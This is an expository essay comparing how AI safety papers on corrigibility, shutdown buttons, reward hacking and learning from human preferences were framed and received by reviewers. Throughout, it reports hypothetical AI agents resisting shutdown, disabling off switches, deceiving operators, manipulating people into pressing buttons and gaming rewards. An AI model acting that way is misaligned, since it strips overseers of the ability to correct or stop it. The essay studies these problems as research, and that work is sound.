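# Framing AI safety theory as machine learning problems or as superintelligence problems

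## Motivating the same theory in two ways

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. In the theoretical part of the field, researchers describe an idealised agent, write down what it values and knows, and prove what it will do. Between 2014 and 2021, a number of papers used this method to study closely related questions, such as whether an agent will let people switch it off. Their authors gave very different reasons for caring about the answers.

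*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents the off switch as a problem about superintelligent machines. People correct a present-day AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. A machine far more intelligent than its programmers could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents, which might leave the programmers with little control. By default, it would also have an incentive to resist correction in order to preserve its current preferences. Soares and Fallenstein want to give the agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the button press. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent that cooperates with correction in this way "corrigible".

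*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one robot and one person. The robot's job is to do what the person wants, but it does not know exactly what that is. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad for her, and a robot that takes this evidence into account has a reason not to disable the switch.

A paper's framing is the motivation, examples and vocabulary it uses to present a problem, as distinct from its formal content (definitions, theorems, proofs and experiments). An AGI framing motivates a result by the behaviour of future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and a machine learning framing motivates it by faults that present or near-future learning systems could show. These labels fit passages better than whole papers, because one paper can use both framings. For example,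 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Alan Turing in 1951 on machines that might think more intelligently than people, and Soares and Fallenstein take one of their main illustrations from a real circuit-design program.

Nearly all of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A designer chooses the rule that turns events into rewards, and that rule may fail to express what the designer meant.

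Much of the theory is about what an agent would do if it already chose well by its own standard, leaving aside how it learns. Utility measures how good an outcome is by that standard. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing a job and 0 otherwise, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody switches it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Disabling it has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. In general, the agent disables the switch whenever *pU* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of being switched off, *U* is the utility of finishing the job and *c* is the utility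 lost by disabling the switch.

That inequality is the same for a robot vacuum cleaner and for a machine smarter than its makers. An author could introduce it with either example, but the choice affects which numbers look plausible. A vacuum cleaner has no means of disabling anything, so its *c* is in effect infinite, and a reader may fairly ask why the result matters for it. A reviewer's reaction to the framing is therefore sometimes relevant.

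Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that reasons at least as well as humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. No such system existed when these papers appeared. Most of the authors rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to define superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein quote his 2014 definition of a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

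### Agent foundations and MIRI's research agenda

Agent foundations is theoretical research on idealised agents, meant to prepare for aligning highly capable AI. The term is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the technical agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for it. On its page for the agenda, MIRI states its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human machine intelligence has a positive impact". MIRI reasons that early work should develop basic concepts and theory, since little is known about how such machines will work.

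Soares and Fallenstein argue explicitly from superintelligence, beginning on the first page. Intelligence gave humans their advantage over other species, and a superintelligent system could likewise develop its own means of control. Nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so by default such a system would have an incentive to take resources that people are using. With most goals, it would therefore conflict with human interests and have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction. From this they derive three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix the mistakes they will inevitably make.

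Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to explain why they want theory for machines that do not yet exist. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches a tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the full tree, but the idea made clear what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of theory for general intelligence before practical systems arrive, because testing alone would not justify confidence where a mistake could be catastrophic.

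Four of the agenda's six topics concern reliable reasoning:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself
- decision theory, or what makes an action the best one available
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason before working out everything that one's knowledge implies
- Vingean reflection (after the writer Vernor Vinge), or how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

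The remaining two are tolerance of human error, which includes the off-switch problem, and the specification of values.

Many of the formal questions make no mention of superintelligence. One is what the induction problem is for an intelligent agent that is part of its environment and computed by it, and a logician could work on it without any view about the future of AI. But the motivation determined which questions made the list. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, that few people were working on, that would help specifically with alignment, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. The last criterion makes sense only for someone who expects AI systems capable of doing research. They also acknowledge that, to some, decision theory and logical uncertainty sound more like general AI theory than alignment work.

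The agenda itself changed framing, at least in its title. It was first called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. According to a note added in July 2016 to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed it to help readers tell it apart from a second agenda on machine learning. MIRI did not mention reviewers or respectability, and the renamed paper was going to appear in an anthology called *The Technological Singularity*, where few readers would have minded the old title.

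The opening pages also changed slightly. In the original, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that it "seems clear" that, barring catastrophe, AI research would one day produce agents at or above the human level. The renamed version makes this forecast conditional on progress continuing unabated, and omits an aside on whether the machines might share resources with people ("Likely not"). The text of the induction problem is identical, and the renamed version still closes with a call to study "superintelligence alignment as soon as possible".

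The second agenda was a larger departure, with both its vocabulary and its list of problems moving towards machine learning. MIRI announced in a post headed *New paper* (2016) that it would devote about half of its research time to this agenda. The central question is about learning systems that "become increasingly intelligent and autonomous", with no threshold at the human level. Taylor and colleagues (2016), who wrote the agenda, kept value specification and error tolerance as the two main approaches, and remarked that many of their eight research areas already interested the wider machine learning community.

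The meaning of "aligned" has drifted in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein use it to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which applies to agents of any ability. The paper lists Soares and Fallenstein among the earlier work it builds on.

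### How the field receives a paper

Reception means what reviewers decided and wrote about a paper, and whether other researchers used the work. These can differ because authors in this field usually post a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read and cite, long before reviewers see it. Some influential papers remain preprints.

A workshop is a small meeting on one topic, often attached to a large conference, that selects papers less strictly. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that acceptance does not count as formal publication, so authors may later submit the same work to a conference. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) both allow this.

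In machine learning, refereed conferences carry most of the prestige that journals carry in other fields. Several reviewers score each submission, the authors reply, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Journals work more slowly and allow repeated revision. Conference review is generally double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, but preprints weaken this anonymity. NeurIPS permits preprints that name the authors and tells reviewers not to look for them, but a reviewer who comes across one anyway may still review the paper.

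A paper's motivation can affect its review scores. ICML (2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning, asks reviewers to rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, each from 1 to 4. A theorem is equally sound whether the introduction discusses superintelligence or household robots. For significance, however, reviewers must consider the question "Does the paper address an important or relevant problem?", and their answer depends largely on the introduction. NeurIPS also warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". This warning comes from people who run the review process, but it concerns a paper's subject, which involves more than its framing.

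Conferences differ in how much of this they let outsiders see.

| Conference | What it publishes under recent rules |
|---|---|
| ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | Reviews, author responses and decisions for all reviewed papers |
| NeurIPS | Reviews of accepted papers; rejected papers only if the authors opt in |
| ICML | Reviews of accepted papers; rejected papers only if the authors opt in |
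| CoRL (Conference on Robot Learning) | Reviews of accepted papers; rejected papers stay private |

The CoRL entry follows CoRL's *instruction for reviews* (2026). ICML described public reviews as new in its 2025 instructions, too late for any paper from 2014 to 2021. Outside ICLR, the public reviews are also mostly of accepted papers. If reviewers rejected a paper for discussing superintelligence, their reasons are therefore among the hardest to find.

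### What "framing alone" would have to mean

Suppose a leading conference accepts a paper about misbehaving household robots, but not a paper on a similar question that opens with superintelligence. Anyone who says that framing alone made the difference is making a claim about how the same paper would have fared with the other introduction, and that version probably does not exist.

Write *R*(*f*, *x*) for the reception of a paper with framing *f* and everything else about it *x*. What anyone can observe is the gap between two real papers, *R*(ML, *x*₁) − *R*(AGI, *x*₂). It splits into two parts:

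[*R*(ML, *x*₁) − *R*(AGI, *x*₁)] + [*R*(AGI, *x*₁) − *R*(AGI, *x*₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of framing on the machine learning paper. The second is the effect of everything else that differs between the two papers, and it can be large even if the first is zero. A confounder is anything in *x* that changed together with the framing and could itself explain the difference in reception. Six recur in the papers of this period:

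- Formalism: reviewers can check a paper in standard reinforcement learning notation more easily than one in formal logic or in a notation of the authors' own.
- Positive or negative result: a method that works gives readers something to use, whereas NeurIPS expects the bar to be high for papers whose main contribution is a negative result.
- Experiments: even a small simulation gives reviewers something to assess besides the assumptions of the proof.
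- Authors' standing: well-known researchers and laboratories attract readers, and a preprint can reveal their names to reviewers.
- Venue: a workshop and the main programme of a large conference apply different standards and draw different audiences.
- Year: the field grew quickly, so a later paper had more potential readers whatever its first page was about.

A clean test would hold all of this constant. Someone would write two versions of one paper with identical theorems and experiments, randomly assign them to reviewers at the same conference in the same year, and repeat this with enough papers to average out differences between reviewers. Conferences could run this test; the NeurIPS program chairs already run randomised experiments on their review process. Authors cannot easily run it themselves, since NeurIPS forbids sending the same work to another archival venue while it is under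 review.

There is also a plausible reason to expect the framing to have some effect on reviewers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, how they evaluate research and which trends they take seriously. They observe that people in AI safety often define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and so treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. A reviewer learns from the introduction which side of such a boundary a paper is on. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are arguing about what the field should include and do not measure how reviewers respond.

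Without a clean test, the most informative evidence comes from papers that share authors or formal machinery but differ in motivation, and from reviews in which a referee explicitly objects to the motivation. Such a review shows that the framing was part of one referee's judgement. Whether it decided the outcome depends on the referees' other objections.

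## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the case for leaving superintelligence out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the explicit argument for a machine learning framing. It was written by six researchers then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and sets out a research agenda, as Soares and Fallenstein had done for MIRI two years earlier. The paper explains why it leaves superintelligence out and proposes experiments for every problem on its list, but it contains no theorems and reports no experiments of its own.

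### The argument for practical problems

Amodei and colleagues write about accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building a learning system. Their argument about framing takes up one paragraph of the introduction:

1. Public discussion of accidents has mostly highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective.
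2. Researchers can discuss accidents productively without these scenarios.
3. Invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Amodei and colleagues cite critics here, among them the computer scientist Ernest Davis.
4. It is therefore usually most productive to describe accident risk through practical issues with current machine learning methods, although these issues may be quite general.
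5. The same issues should become more important as AI systems grow more capable and take on more important functions.

Amodei and colleagues leave superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because they think the discussion is more useful without it. They do not claim that superintelligence is impossible or harmless, and they expect their kind of work to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

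The second step works only for problems that have some counterpart in current systems. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, a problem that cleaning robots do not face. Neither this question nor logical uncertainty is among the five concrete problems. The framing therefore also affected which problems the agenda includes, which makes it hard to compare the agendas as two presentations of the same problems.

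Readers worried about superintelligence have most reason to examine the fifth step. Early experiments are good preparation if faults in advanced systems grow out of faults that researchers can already produce, but they may miss the most dangerous faults if those appear only once a system can, for example, deceive the people testing it. Amodei and colleagues expect the problems to carry over, but offer little argument for this beyond three trends: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy.

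"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also needs those trends to show that some of the problems matter. It concedes that in "today's relatively simple systems" reward hacking may not occur, or that designers can correct it without much harm, but it warns about agents that act over longer timescales. It proposes a trip wire as one safeguard, a deliberate vulnerability that raises an alarm if the agent exploits it, and notes that a sufficiently capable agent might see through it. This argument depends on future capability, even though it doesn't use the word "superintelligence".

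Near the end, Amodei and colleagues describe MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "Futurist Community". They say MIRI has studied several of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" but has not focused much on modern machine learning. They were in contact with MIRI, however, and their acknowledgements thank Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's own machine learning agenda of the same year.

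### Five problems for one cleaning robot

A fictional robot that cleans an office illustrates all five problems.

| Problem | What could go wrong | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Informal writing on "low impact agents" |
| Reward hacking | The robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision | Theoretical work on wireheading |
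| Scalable oversight | The robot cannot keep asking people what they have lost, and throws away a phone | Christiano's essays on AI control, and semi-supervised learning |
| Safe exploration | The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A large literature in reinforcement learning |
| Distributional shift | The robot uses its office cleaning strategies on a factory floor | Statistics, econometrics and machine learning |

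Safe exploration and distributional shift were established research subjects, and Amodei and colleagues spend much of those sections reviewing earlier work. Machine learning researchers had paid less attention to side effects and reward hacking, and the closest earlier work on these came largely from people thinking about advanced AI. By putting all five of its problems on one list, the paper presented the unfamiliar ones to machine learning researchers as belonging with the familiar ones.

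The section on side effects shows how an idea about low-impact agents becomes a technical question. Suppose the robot starts in state *s*₀ and is now in state *s*ᵢ. A designer could discourage it from changing the room by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀). But this penalises every change, whoever causes it, so the robot would have a reason to undo what other people do. A better penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. The designer then has to define "nothing", which is difficult because suddenly stopping may not be passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

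Another option is to penalise the robot's potential influence. One existing measure of this is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely its actions can determine what happens next. But Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that can cut power to a million homes by pressing a button gets only one bit of empowerment from it, since it can either press or not press. Penalising empowerment could also give the agent a reason to destroy a vase now to remove its option of breaking it later.

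In the same section, Amodei and colleagues mention cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together towards the person's goals, and say it can help ensure that the robot does not stop the person from switching it off. They call the shutdown issue "an interesting problem in its own right" in a parenthetical remark, but do not pursue it there. In MIRI's agenda, shutdown falls under one of the six main topics.

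Reward hacking is the clearest case of an older idea in a new framing. Amodei and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. They treat wireheading as one of six ways reward hacking can arise. A sensor may show the agent only part of what the designer cares about, or a complicated program may contain an exploitable bug. A measure may also stop tracking success once an agent optimises it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.

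The broader definition includes cases that had already happened. An advertising algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads even more popular, so clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. A genetic algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein had also used a circuit-design program as an illustration, so real examples were available under either framing. Here the formal content changed along with the framing, because a theorem about wireheading does not automatically apply to bleach or advertisements.

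### Learning from human preferences

Two of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, soon published work on a version of scalable oversight at a refereed conference. *Concrete Problems* had suggested that an agent should be able to learn Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the reward function.

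The paper opens with the difficulty of writing a reward function for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The resulting behaviour often scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. Christiano and colleagues connect this to "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Bostrom's book on superintelligence, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about "supersmart robots", and *Concrete Problems*. In the final paragraph, they hope that powerful systems can serve "complex human values". The rest of their motivation is to make reinforcement learning work on more tasks, so the paper has a machine learning framing that briefly includes an AGI framing.

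The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and tries to maximise a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its predictions to fit these choices. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is

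exp *R*(A) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B)).

With totals of 2 and 1, for instance, the formula gives about a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Training makes people's choices as probable as possible under this formula, after allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal on most of the games but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour. They had no reward function for this task and did not know how to write one.

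One test produced a small case of reward hacking. A program, instead of a person, compared the clips and always chose the one with the higher true reward. When it supplied comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured just part of the true reward in Pong. Agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

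NIPS (2017), now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". The reviewer also noted that it offered little theory and no guarantees. Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third found it clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and wanted a better explanation of why agents trained on synthetic preferences sometimes did better than agents given the true reward.

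None of the reviewers mentioned long-term safety, misalignment or human values. They judged the paper as a contribution to preference-based reinforcement learning, and disagreed mainly about how new it was. The reviewer who called the problem important described it as learning when the reward function is unclear. The submitted version may have differed from the preprint, but if it contained the same references to Bostrom and Russell, the reviewers didn't comment on them.

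That is weak evidence about framing, because the paper also had a working method, large experiments, standard notation and authors from OpenAI and DeepMind.

### The dispute over near-term applications

Five years after the preference paper, its first author gave a more alarming reason for working on alignment. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) writes that his most important reason is the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he puts at around 10–20%. He still considers current systems useful for testing alignment methods, and is particularly interested in training them to be honest. ChatGPT, for example, makes up facts and may defend them when a user objects.

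Christiano worries about how the public will understand alignment. Companies can use alignment methods to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive. If those products become the best-known successes of alignment, people who find them frustrating may turn against alignment research as a whole, including work to prevent catastrophe. In his view, alignment gives developers control over how a system behaves, and how they should use that control is a separate question.

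Christiano's position is compatible with *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote, since a researcher can care most about extinction and still think that practical examples make for better discussions. But in the post he points out that a practical example that makes a problem easier to discuss can also lead people to mistake the example for the purpose, a drawback the 2016 argument leaves out.

Stephen Casper replied in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (2022). He accepts the worry about inoffensive products but wants researchers to stress the connection with present uses. He argues that harms from these uses matter in themselves and that solving them would produce tools and laws that could help later. Making self-driving cars safe, for instance, would require better ways to detect and handle anomalies. Casper also thinks that people concerned with existential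 risk have made unnecessary enemies by dismissing near-term work, and that this causes more backlash than anything companies do to their chatbots. He calls this "overwhelmingly clear", although his evidence is mainly his own conversations. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the people building AI see many near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds" and that existential safety researchers should keep their distance from them.

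Christiano agreed with much of Casper's reply, but did not want people to judge his work by the wrong standard. He was studying how to detect anomalies in a model's internal workings, for use on systems that might deceive their overseers. Someone who took this for research on preventing car crashes would find many of his technical choices strange, and he thought trying to satisfy such a reviewer would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Others might support the work for reasons that did not apply to it. Casper doubted that the methods would be so specialised, since a tool that finds hidden faults in one kind of model ought to help with others.

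Their disagreement depends on how well methods transfer, which may vary by method. Learning from preferences is useful for simulated robots whether or not anyone is worried about superintelligence. But if a method addresses only deception by very capable systems, an introduction about near-term problems would mislead reviewers about its purpose.

### Testing the categories against real accidents

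Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, make the opposite objection, that the five problems are too far removed from how AI systems fail in practice. Their short workshop paper compares three of the problems with real cases. It appeared online in 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe look at two fatal crashes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could monitor operators after the fact but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system, but relied on it too heavily and was not ready to act. Formal work on off switches is usually about whether a machine would let a person use the switch, which was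 not the problem in the Tesla crash.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over subscribers' private records. They argue that companies sometimes knowingly build products that will harm other people, so it is misleading to assume that the designer means well and the system departs from the plan. Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when evidence from very few patients was enough for a new drug to change how lung cancer was treated.

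They conclude from these cases that safety research should examine engineering practice, derive its categories from real incidents and consider everyone a system affects. The cleaning robot is imaginary, which shows that a machine learning framing can use familiar technology and still describe an accident that has never happened.

*Concrete Problems* contains a partial reply. Amodei and colleagues limit their subject to accidents and list privacy, fairness and policy as separate topics of "urgency and great promise", so the Netflix case is outside their scope. Their categories also fit part of the Tesla crash. The car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and in their section on distributional shift they warn that a vision system checking whether a route is clear may fail silently on unfamiliar input. Raji and Dobbe do not test that category. The Uber case is harder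 to answer, because managers neglected an existing monitoring system. A better exploration algorithm might have prevented the crash, but it would not have fixed the company's safety culture.

### Later use of the vocabulary

The term "scalable oversight" is still used, but with a more ambitious meaning. *What just happened?*, a critical retrospective written after September 2025 by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, applies it to three proposals from around 2018: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. All three were plans for aligning systems much more capable than the robot in *Concrete Problems* that needs to ask about a lost phone. The retrospective describes *Concrete Problems* as an early step in a shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach to alignment.

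Its author regards much of that shift as a failure. Researchers applied learning from human preferences first to simple simulated tasks and then to language models, and the method contributed to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and to ChatGPT. The author thinks someone interested only in more capable AI would have done most of this engineering work the same way. Christiano disputes how much the method mattered, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect after ordinary training on good dialogues. In reply, the author cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters.

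On either account, other researchers adopted the preference method very widely, as the favourable NIPS reviewer had expected. The method's commercial usefulness, rather than its framing, could well explain why.

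## The shutdown button: Corrigibility and Safely Interruptible Agents

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, co-wrote two papers about stopping an AI system. *Corrigibility*, which appeared at a workshop in January 2015, bases its argument on machines that come to match or exceed human intelligence. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which appeared at a conference in June 2016, is about machines that learn by trial and error while a person supervises them. The shared author makes the papers easier to compare, but his co-authors changed from three researchers at MIRI to Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind.

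### The shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*

Programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly on the first attempt, so Soares and colleagues want people to be able to correct an agent later. They explain that a highly intelligent agent would have a reason to resist, because an agent that maximises some utility function *U* will usually achieve more *U* if it keeps doing so. This is true even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

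Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking access to the button. The agent would still gain from deception, so it would search for kinds the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also doubt that it would be enough to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, as the off-switch game later did.

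The formal work in *Corrigibility* is about a single shutdown button, which is meant as a small model of correction in general, not as something to attach to a real agent. The problem arises only for an agent with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the programmers or building other agents that have no button. So the AGI framing also determines which actions the model has to allow for.

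Soares and colleagues want a utility function that meets at least five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. *U*ₙ is the programmers' first attempt at a normal goal, which may be wrong, and *U*ₛ is a utility function that rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does. But an agent that expects 10 from its normal goal gains by preventing the press if shutting down is worth 2, and by causing it if shutting down is worth 50. In the second case, an agent that can't reach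 the button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

Setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's that the paper adapts, makes the adjustment automatic. If *a*₁ is the agent's first action, its utility becomes

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button, and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does,

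where *f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

E stands for expected value. If the agent expects 10 from its normal goal and 2 from shutting down, *f* is 8 and both cases are worth 10. The agent will then give up nothing to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because *f* doesn't depend on its second action and only *U*ₛ then affects its choice.

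However, the same adjustment makes the agent careless about the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that making the machinery obey shutdown commands would reduce the value of the normal goal from 10 to 9.9, and that omitting this feature would reduce the value of a shutdown from 2 to −1,000. If the agent includes the feature, *f* is 7.9 and the agent's expected utility is 9.9. If it omits the feature, *f* rises to 1,010 and its expected utility is 10. The agent therefore omits the feature, because the adjustment compensates it for all the damage the machinery would do during a shutdown.

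A second failure arises because the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then imply heads, so by the formula this plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. In a more complex setting, an agent without access to its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

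Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The agent would consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what an unpressed button implies about the coin. They are less hopeful about the machinery, since indifference works by compensating the agent. It is also unclear how much of its normal goal an agent should sacrifice to stay easy to shut down, or what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They conclude that no solution exists yet and that one may require giving up utility maximisation.

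### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts from the more ordinary problem that a reinforcement learning agent in a complex environment will sometimes behave badly, and a supervisor may need to press "the big red button". If the agent loses reward whenever this happens, it may learn to avoid interruptions, for instance by disabling the button.

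Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The average reward for a trip outside is then 0.5, less than the robot gets for sorting, so it has a reason to stay indoors, although its owner still considers the outside work more important. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though the interruptions were not part of its task.

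In "Safely Interruptible Agents", pressing the button makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy comes to do as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again.

Two standard algorithms give different results. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table that estimates the value of each action in each situation, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. After every step, they move one entry part of the way towards a target. If *r* is the reward just received, γ the discount on the future and *s*′ the new situation, the targets are

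- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the value of the best action in *s*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the value of the action that the agent actually takes next in *s*′).

Suppose the discount is 0.9, there is no immediate reward, the best next action is worth 10, and an interruption forces an action worth 0. Q-learning's target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether or not anyone interrupts. Ignoring the agent's occasional random exploration, Sarsa's target is 9 without an interruption and 0 with one, so it averages 4.5 if people interrupt half the time. Given an alternative route worth 6, the Sarsa agent would then avoid the place where people interrupt it, while the Q-learning agent would keep going there.

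Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa can fail in this way in a world with two states. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for staying or 1 for moving to the second. There it can get 1 again, but an interruption forces an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent learns to stay. A small change to Sarsa fixes this problem. When someone interrupts, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

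The guarantee for Q-learning holds in the long run and requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so the agent must at first ignore some of them, which means the red button doesn't always work. In one permitted schedule, an interruption takes effect at step *t* with probability 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces this share.

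### What changed besides the introduction

| | Soares and colleagues | Orseau and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening concern | Systems that surpass human general intelligence could stop people from pulling the plug | Learning agents will sometimes misbehave, and a supervisor must be able to step in |
| Main illustration | An agent that builds machinery or other agents | A warehouse robot in the rain |
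| The designer's goal | Possibly wrong | Correct by assumption |
| Formal method | A three-step model of a utility maximiser | Convergence proofs for learning algorithms |
| Main result | No proposal meets all five requirements | Q-learning already qualifies, and Sarsa does after a small change |
| Venue | AI and Ethics workshop at AAAI | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) |

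The introductions overlap more than the table shows. Soares and colleagues mention the real circuit-design program that turned a circuit board into a radio. Orseau and Armstrong, at the end of their introduction, cite Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro for the concern that a "superintelligent" agent may resist being shut down. They offer a counterexample and prove at length that even an ideal agent, which can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. *Corrigibility* cites the same two writers for its claim that almost all rational agents have an incentive to preserve their goals. A single agent that tolerates interruption does not contradict that claim.

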